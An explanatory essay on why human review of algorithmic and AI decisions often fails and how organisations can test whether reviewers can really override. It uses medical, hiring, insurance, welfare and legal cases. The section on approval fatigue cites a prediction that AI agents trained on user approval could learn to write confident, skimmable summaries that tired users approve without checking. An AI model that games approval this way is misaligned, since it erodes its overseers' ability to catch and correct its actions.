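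Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound and picture of the heartbeat also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then change it. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves.

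With the AI's recommendations, participants classified 81% of recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Cognitive forcing, which required participants to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, did not help. In the last block, the final answers of participants who had answered first were 52% correct, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, but every answer they changed to match the AI in the last block went from right to wrong.

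Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses had fallen faster than their trust in the AI, so they may have blamed themselves for the disagreements.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants failed the first standard because they were 81% accurate with the AI, which was 90% accurate alone. In the later blocks they met the first standard but failed the second, doing better than the AI but worse than the unassisted answers. A hospital with a broken AI would therefore have done better with these doctors overseeing it than with the AI alone,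 but better still with the doctors working unassisted.

The experiment is small and artificial. The participants had no patient to examine, and few real systems decline from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. But many real failures would be harder to spot, and a doctor on a busy ward would have less time to think about them.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring them or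 lending to them. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided without help. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest got theirs from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

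The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a much higher grade than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Frequent disagreement with an AI does not prove that a reviewer is independent, because the reviewer can reject much of a biased system's advice and still absorb some of its bias.

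People may defer to an AI more when they have less reason to disagree with it. In a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the racial bias of a simulated AI. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so nothing in their applications contradicted the AI's ranking.

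Gaudeul and colleagues also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, which help explain why someone might notice unfairness and go along with it. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole group, but an officer who thinks this way will not correct unfair refusals until the lender makes clear that it wants this.

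### Where reviewers did help

Human review does not always fail. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

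People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

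Organisations tend to buy AI for tasks that it does better than their staff, and on those tasks a reviewer is likely to reduce accuracy. Even so, a reviewer who lowers accuracy from 73% to 69% could be worth keeping if the mistakes they prevent are much more serious than the ones they add.

The experiments may also underestimate what reviewers could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled results. A typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, and only 10 of the papers included feedback on which answers were correct. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, although the estimate was uncertain. When people received explanations but no feedback, the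 two together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone.

None of the studies directly compared groups with and without feedback, so something else may explain the difference. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

If feedback does matter, the lender's credit officer would find it hard to improve, because the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. A doctor reviewing heart sounds could at least check some of their answers against later scans.

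People also correct algorithms outside the laboratory. Green cites an evaluation of a tool that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and people who took control when their self-driving car was heading into danger. Child welfare staff may do well because they know things about a family that are not in the data.

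### Cigna's claim denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening the patient's file, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A Cigna program called PXDX checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial.

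A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds. Cigna's internal documents showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. If a proper review took five minutes, those claims would have taken about 30 doctors working full-time.

PXDX only checked claims against a list, so it was much simpler than most AI. But a doctor who does not open the file could not correct a more sophisticated system either.

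The speed was part of the business case. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay a small claim than to review it. PXDX let Cigna refuse such claims cheaply. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a careful review of each file could have cost. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

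Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The company declined to answer further questions. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team that developed the list, said the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

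The documents do not show how many of the denials were wrong, but at least one was. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and an independent reviewer decided seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would never have come to its attention. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued in California, alleging that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

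### Polish job centres

Clerks in Polish job centres very rarely changed the computer's decision, even though they met the people it affected. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, clerks interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8.

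HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Those in profile III had less chance of getting help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be in that group.

The clerks' reluctance to change profiles probably did not come from trust in the software. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These are job centres' views of the whole system, so they do not prove that a clerk thought any particular profile was wrong. Still, staff who thought so little of the software are unlikely to have agreed with almost all of its results.

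Clerks could blame the computer for a profile they accepted, but would have had to take responsibility for one they changed. The interview also made it hard to record what was unusual about someone. For example, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work offered 22 fixed answers, and a clerk had to choose one even if none fitted. The clerks' power to correct individual profiles did little to solve the problem. Unemployed people complained, and Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court.

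### Approval fatigue with AI agents

AI agents often ask their users for permission during tasks with many steps, such as editing files or making payments. Users who get too many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

Suppose an agent working on the lender's software asks a developer for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do serious damage. The developer will see a harmful request about once every two working weeks, among 999 harmless ones. By then they may be approving requests without reading them.

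Even an attentive developer may struggle to spot an error, because agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them properly. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail in the unusual cases where the developer is most needed.

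Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", also predict a feedback loop. If companies train agents to win users' approval, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful. The paper draws together earlier research and adds no new data, so this loop is a plausible risk, not an observed one.

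Mitchell and colleagues distinguish agents from search engines in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only provides results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to keep track of the agent's plan as it acts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking for approval, but also interrupt them more often. These users may have adapted by watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. That could be a better use of their attention, although a count of interruptions doesn't show whether they stopped the agent at the right moments.

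Companies could let agents take harmless actions without asking and group related actions into one permission request. A developer might then get ten requests a day instead of 100. Each would take longer to read, but the developer would have more reason to read it.

### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Governments often rely on human review to make algorithms acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches:

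| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a person who only signs |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override algorithms for the worse |
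| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely |

The objection to giving human reviewers discretion rests partly on evidence from American courts. Judges in several places often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also added unfairness of their own, because they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

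Green's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People cannot reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Oversight policies assume that they can, and let governments use risky algorithms on that condition.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms acceptable without making them much safer.
4. They also shift the blame for any harm from the leaders and vendors who chose the algorithm to the staff who work with it.

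The experiments on heart sounds and hiring support the first step of Green's argument, that human oversight fails. The results from Allegheny County and the bird-identification task show that it does not always fail, but Green's argument does not require that. When results are mixed, a government still cannot assume that oversight will work in a new setting.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useless if it must not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify that influence. Reliance on human review is still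 common in medicine, where the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

The third step depends on what would have happened without the policy. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 600 people a year, and the credit officer catches one mistake in ten without adding any. The review spares 60 people. But suppose the lender's executives use the review to justify buying a cheaper model that wrongly refuses 750. The officer catches 75 of these mistakes, which leaves 675 people wrongly refused, more than the 600 the better model would have refused with no reviewer. At this catch rate, the review does more harm than good if it leads the lender to accept a model that makes over 11% more mistakes. Green shows that courts and agencies have used human oversight to defend their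 algorithms, but does not measure how much worse those algorithms were than the ones they would otherwise have accepted.

### Would removing the reviewer be worse?

One objection to Green is that a weak reviewer is better than none, which is true if the algorithm stays the same and the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. If the lender dismissed its credit officer and kept its model, 60 more people a year would be wrongly refused. Green agrees that governments should not remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

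The legal scholar Price would go further than Green in some cases. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to test how AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians. Experts could check random samples once it is in use. Price argues that such systems would depend less on overworked clinicians and could give more people access to care. A clinic without a specialist cannot safely use an AI that needs a specialist to check it.

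Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be ruled out no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For others, the agency would have to show that the algorithm was well tested and open to scrutiny, and that the decision did not depend too heavily on individual circumstances.

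If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need evidence that they could do the job. Green suggests experiments with ordinary people, then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and continued checks after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the council's approval.

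Institutional oversight, which requires an agency to report on its plans for an algorithm and an elected body to approve them, would make it harder for the agency to adopt a bad algorithm and promise that someone will catch its mistakes. But the agency could write its report after deciding, and a busy council could approve the report without understanding it. The oversight would then be as nominal as the human review it replaced. This approach also suits governments better than private companies, which have no elected body to approve their plans. A lender could still adopt the most useful part by testing whether its officers reverse the refusals they should before relying on them to do so.

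### The moral crumple zone

The last step of Green's argument, about blame, draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* quotes Elish as saying that this person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities". Elish adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

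Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, as Green accepts, but the chief and the companies were responsible for putting such an unreliable system into use.

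In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a system that usually works.

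The operator took the criminal blame, as Elish's idea would predict. But the operator had more control than many people in a moral crumple zone, because anyone watching the road could have braked. Putting the phone away would also have been much easier than judging whether a credit score is right.

The operator had control and was at fault for looking at the phone, but Uber was also at fault. It relied on one person's attention to protect the public from a system it was still testing. That person had to watch for hours in case of a rare failure, a task that decades of automation research had shown people do badly.

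## What genuine authority to override requires, and how to test for it

Override authority is the power to reject or stop an AI output, with the knowledge, time and protection needed to use it. Cigna's doctors had the formal power to approve a claim, but at 1.2 seconds per claim they could not have known which claims deserved approval. An employer can grant the power in a job description, but the knowledge, time and protection depend on how the employer organises the work.

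Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it.
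- Self-control: they can choose any available course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

Gaube and colleagues build on this account by adding conditions that only the organisation can provide, including enough time, suitable training, clear roles and a way to escalate problems to someone who can fix the cause.

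### One refusal, eight officers

In the earlier example, the lender's model refused an applicant because her credit file includes another woman's missed payments. Suppose eight credit officers each have everything they need to override that refusal except one thing.

An officer without causal power notices that the file contains two dates of birth and clicks "reverse", but this only adds a note that nobody reads, and the refusal letter goes out that evening. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. By contrast, a worker who can halt a whole production line has causal power, even if halting it is expensive and there is rarely a good reason to do so.

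An officer without epistemic access has the power to reverse the refusal but sees only the score and the words "missed payments". An extra line on the screen showing the two dates of birth might be enough, and the officer would not need to understand the model's mathematics.

Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, depends on alertness as well as character. Their examples of what can weaken it include severe lack of sleep and work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An officer near the end of a long shift may look straight at the two dates and not take them in.

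The officer without fitting intentions notices the dates, understands them and lets the refusal stand, because the lender cuts officers' bonuses when loans they approved go into default. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager has to prevent unfairness and invite only the best-rated candidates. Some reviewers have worse motives. A racist who oversees university admissions could use real override authority to reject people of colour the software ranked highly.

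The other four officers lack something that the lender should have provided:

- Time: the officer has two and a half minutes for a file that takes six to read. In an extreme case, time pressure also removes causal power, for example if the letter goes out automatically before the officer can stop it.
- Training: the officer sees the second date of birth but takes it for a typing error, because nobody has explained that the credit agency sometimes merges two people's files.
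- Clear roles: the officer assumes that the fraud team checks identities, and the fraud team assumes that the officer does. When Gaube and colleagues worked through an example of AI in hiring, they found a similar risk with two official overseers.
- Escalation: the officer reverses the refusal and the applicant gets her loan. But the agency has merged 300 other files in the same way, and the officer has nobody to tell.

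In the hiring example, software transcribes and scores recorded interviews. It makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor and the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager who notices these errors can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently, but can't repair the software. The manager reports the problem to a technician, who can switch the scoring off, and to a compliance officer, who judges whether the scoring is unfair.

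According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, an officer who could not have known about the merged file is not to blame for the refusal, which is a reason not to make the reviewer a moral crumple zone. People seem to share part of this view. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

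The conditions are vague about how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this because different systems need different controls. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that rates university applicants may only need the power to disregard its advice. But they also say that people know enough if they know enough to achieve their objectives, so the lender can't tell from a job description whether its officers qualify. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which the lender can test.

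Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to look for mistakes in 82 test answers graded by an AI, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The lender could send its officers the files most likely to contain an error, such as those with two dates of birth. It should also send some files chosen at random, because the selection software will miss problems that nobody expected.

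### Screeners in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners, who overrode many of their tool's errors, had several of these advantages. The tool, introduced in August 2016, uses public records to score each reported case from 1 to 20. It flags a case for "mandatory" investigation when it predicts a high risk that the child will have to leave home, but a screener can close the case with a supervisor's approval.

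The county later discovered a technical fault that had made some scores too high and others too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the score each case should have had and compared it with the score the screeners saw and the decision they made. The screeners investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake.

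They did even better when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed supported these choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

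The screeners probably did not know that the tool was faulty. It displayed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have noticed the fault if they had seen the figures behind it. But the screeners had heard the call, and they could look up the original records, which were correct, and had time to read them. They had also learned to make decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer with independent information can reach the right decision without finding out that the software is wrong.

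The screeners still followed more than half of the mistaken flags. A flag counts as mistaken if the tool would not have produced it with the correct data. The child may still have been at risk, and most of the scoring errors were small. The study had no comparison group of screeners without the records or the experience, so it is unclear which advantage mattered more. Staff who start after the tool's introduction may do worse because they have never worked without a score.

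The screeners also made less racially unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone, according to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). But in a field experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), giving child-protection workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in the investigation of low-risk children. Smaller disparities don't prove that children were safer, but both studies support letting staff treat a score as one source of information among several.

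### Case managers at naviHealth

Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, reportedly had much less freedom. The company manages care after a hospital stay for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million earlier patients to predict when they can leave a nursing home.

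Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the algorithm in a series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. In one case from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Walter's insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before that, a naviHealth medical director had reviewed the case and cited the prediction. According to the medical notes, Walter could not get dressed or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed Walter thousands of dollars.

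Later articles in the series described pressure on staff. naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, then narrowed the target to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a 17-day prediction, 1% is about four hours. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* calls this an overall target, so a long stay for one patient could perhaps offset a short stay for another. It adds that employees who strayed from the predictions could lose their jobs. When some argued that a patient needed more time, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm. These employees could recognise a bad prediction and had someone to report it to, but this did not help the patient.

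naviHealth told STAT that its tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only guides staff, families and care providers. A spokesperson also said that the predictions "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. This could be formally true even if the reporting is accurate, because a person can make every decision under Medicare's rules while a target pushes that person towards the predicted date.

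The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken a leg and an ankle, is among those who sued UnitedHealth over the algorithm in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), by late September 2026 the case had survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information. The allegations remain unproven.

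The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can infer little from the 18 about the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed. The lawsuit therefore does not show that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, although news reports often quote it that way.

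Allegheny's screeners also faced an obstacle to overriding the tool, since they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case. They still closed about a third of flagged cases. Asking for approval takes effort but is an ordinary part of the job, whereas naviHealth's staff reportedly risked dismissal.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Lawmakers in Europe, Britain and California have all tried to distinguish a real reviewer from someone who only signs off. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, adding a token reviewer does not avoid this rule, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

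The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore cannot show that Article 22 doesn't apply just by pointing to an employee who makes the final choice. But the court set no percentage for "strongly". If the invented lender's officers confirm 99% of refusals, they may be relying too much on the score, or the score may usually be right.

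The EU AI Act divides the duty between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in these articles, but almost nothing about fitting intentions. They also point out that Article 14's list of abilities does not mention understanding the system's inputs, which the lender's officer would need to do to spot a merged credit file.

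These duties start on 2 December 2027, as do the Act's other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Bauer describes draft guidelines from the European Commission under which a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. Bauer warns that a regulator can easily check whether a company has appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether that person could really override the system.

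California's privacy regulator has a more specific test, which businesses already using automated tools for important decisions must apply from January 2027. A human is involved only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret and use the output
- analyses it together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to change the decision.

This test requires a real review as well as the power to carry one out, so a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would fail it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves that phrase mostly undefined, although ministers can add detail through regulations.

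None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. They also barely address incentives. An employee could know how to read a prediction, study the patient's notes and have written authority to extend the stay, yet still expect to lose their job for extending it.

### Why an override rate proves little

Companies that want to prove their reviewers are independent may point to how often they override the AI. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, 500 of them wrong, and the reviewer overrides 300. That override rate of 3% could describe two very different reviewers:

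| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 300 of 500 | 15 of 500 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0 of 9,500 | 285 of 9,500 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 770 |

Reviewer A removes more than half of the errors. Reviewer B makes things worse and would do just as well by overriding 3% of the decisions at random.

A company can work out when review helps from three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. For every output the AI produces, the reviewer removes *e* × *d* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

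*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the error rate is 5% and a reviewer spoils 3% of correct outputs, *d* has to be more than 0.95 × 0.03 / 0.05, or 57%. Reviewer A easily passes because A catches 60% of errors and spoils no correct outputs, while Reviewer B catches only 3% of errors.

By the same rule, review becomes harder to justify as AI improves. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer who spoils 3% of correct outputs only has to catch more than 12% of the errors to do more good than harm. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer would do more harm than good even if they caught every error, spoiling about 297 correct outputs for every 100 errors they removed.

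This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the lender considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a loan to someone who defaults, each wrongful refusal that its officers overturn counts double, and the 57% threshold falls to 28.5%. The lender's executives and its applicants may disagree about how to weigh these mistakes, so the lender should set the weighting before seeing the results. The rule also assumes that overriding a wrong answer produces a right one. That is true of a yes-or-no decision, but someone who changes a predicted stay from 17 days to 25 may still be wrong.

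A reviewer cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they override. If the AI makes 500 errors and the reviewer overrides ten outputs, the reviewer has corrected at most 2% of the errors. A very low override rate can therefore reveal that oversight is nominal if the company has good evidence of how often the AI is wrong, but a high rate cannot prove that oversight works.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

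The lender can measure *d* by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong into the officers' ordinary work. Airports similarly use software to add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage and see whether the staff notice.

The lender has no repayment records for people it refused, but it could take the files of 100 past borrowers who repaid their loans, add someone else's missed payments to each, and present them to its officers as new refusals. The officers would know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are tests. No applicant would be at risk, because none of these borrowers is waiting for a decision.

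Suppose the officers catch 12 of the 100 errors. Allowing for chance, their true catch rate is probably between 7% and 20%. That is far below 57%, so the lender can conclude that its review is failing without a larger test. A result of 60 would be harder to interpret, because the range would be 50% to 69%, which includes 57%. Even if the officers caught 600 out of 1,000, the range would be about 57% to 63%, and the lender could only just conclude that they were good enough.

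The lender also has to measure *f*, or the officers could get a perfect result by reversing every refusal. It could include the files of past borrowers who defaulted and count how many the officers approve. The estimate needs to be precise, because at an error rate of 5% each extra percentage point of *f* raises the required catch rate by 19 points. If the officers approve 30 out of 1,000 defaulters, *f* is probably between 2.1% and 4.2%, so the required catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 81%.

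Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. If ten of 10,000 real outputs are wrong and the lender adds 100 planted errors, mistakes become 11 times as common, and officers who keep finding them may start to look harder. The lender can limit this by spreading the test over several months. The test also measures only how well officers catch the kinds of error the lender thought to plant. Officers who spot merged files may still miss an income the software has misread.

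In some jobs a live test would be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically run a trial that gave child-welfare screeners false scores on real calls. The fault in Allegheny's scoring tool amounted to an accidental version of that trial. Without such an accident, an agency could test screeners on old cases with known outcomes, although they may be less careful when they know that no child is at risk.

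A poor result does not show which condition is missing, so the lender should vary the test. It could give some officers twice as long and others a screen that highlights conflicting dates of birth. If extra time raises the catch rate from 12% to 50% and the new screen makes no difference, the lender needs more officers rather than new software. It should also ask whether anyone noticed an error but let the refusal stand, since neither more time nor a better screen would fix that. Finally, it should follow a few reversals through to the letter the applicant would receive, to check that the "reverse" button works.

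### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Sterz and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's output only after they have reached their own view. A score can act as an anchor, making people notice the facts that fit it and overlook the rest. For example, a judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant may pay more attention to the evidence that the defendant is dangerous.

The evidence for this technique is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case before their final decision partly countered anchoring, although people liked the system less. But in the trial of doctors with a failing AI, those who had to answer first did no better. A sound first opinion helps only if the reviewer keeps it when the AI disagrees. It also has to be the reviewer's own. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) mentions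 contractors who graded answers for OpenAI and reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do it.

The lender's officers review only refusals, so they know the model's decision before they open a file, even if the lender hides the score. To get an independent opinion, the lender would also have to mix in approved applications. Doing this for every refusal would at least double the officers' work, but a sample of 400 refusals and 400 approvals a year would take 160 hours at 12 minutes each. If officers would refuse 70% of the sampled refusals without knowing the model's decision, but confirm 99% when they know it, the model is influencing them heavily. Reviewing this sample would also help officers keep the skill of assessing an application from scratch, which Allegheny's screeners already had when their tool arrived.

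### Protecting people who override

naviHealth's staff reportedly risked dismissal if they departed from the predictions, but there are less obvious penalties for overriding an AI. McClune argues in an opinion piece that AI systems themselves penalise the person who corrects them, because the model determines what counts as normal correction and can leave the user no choice but to start over. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who have to file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they doubt they can explain it well.

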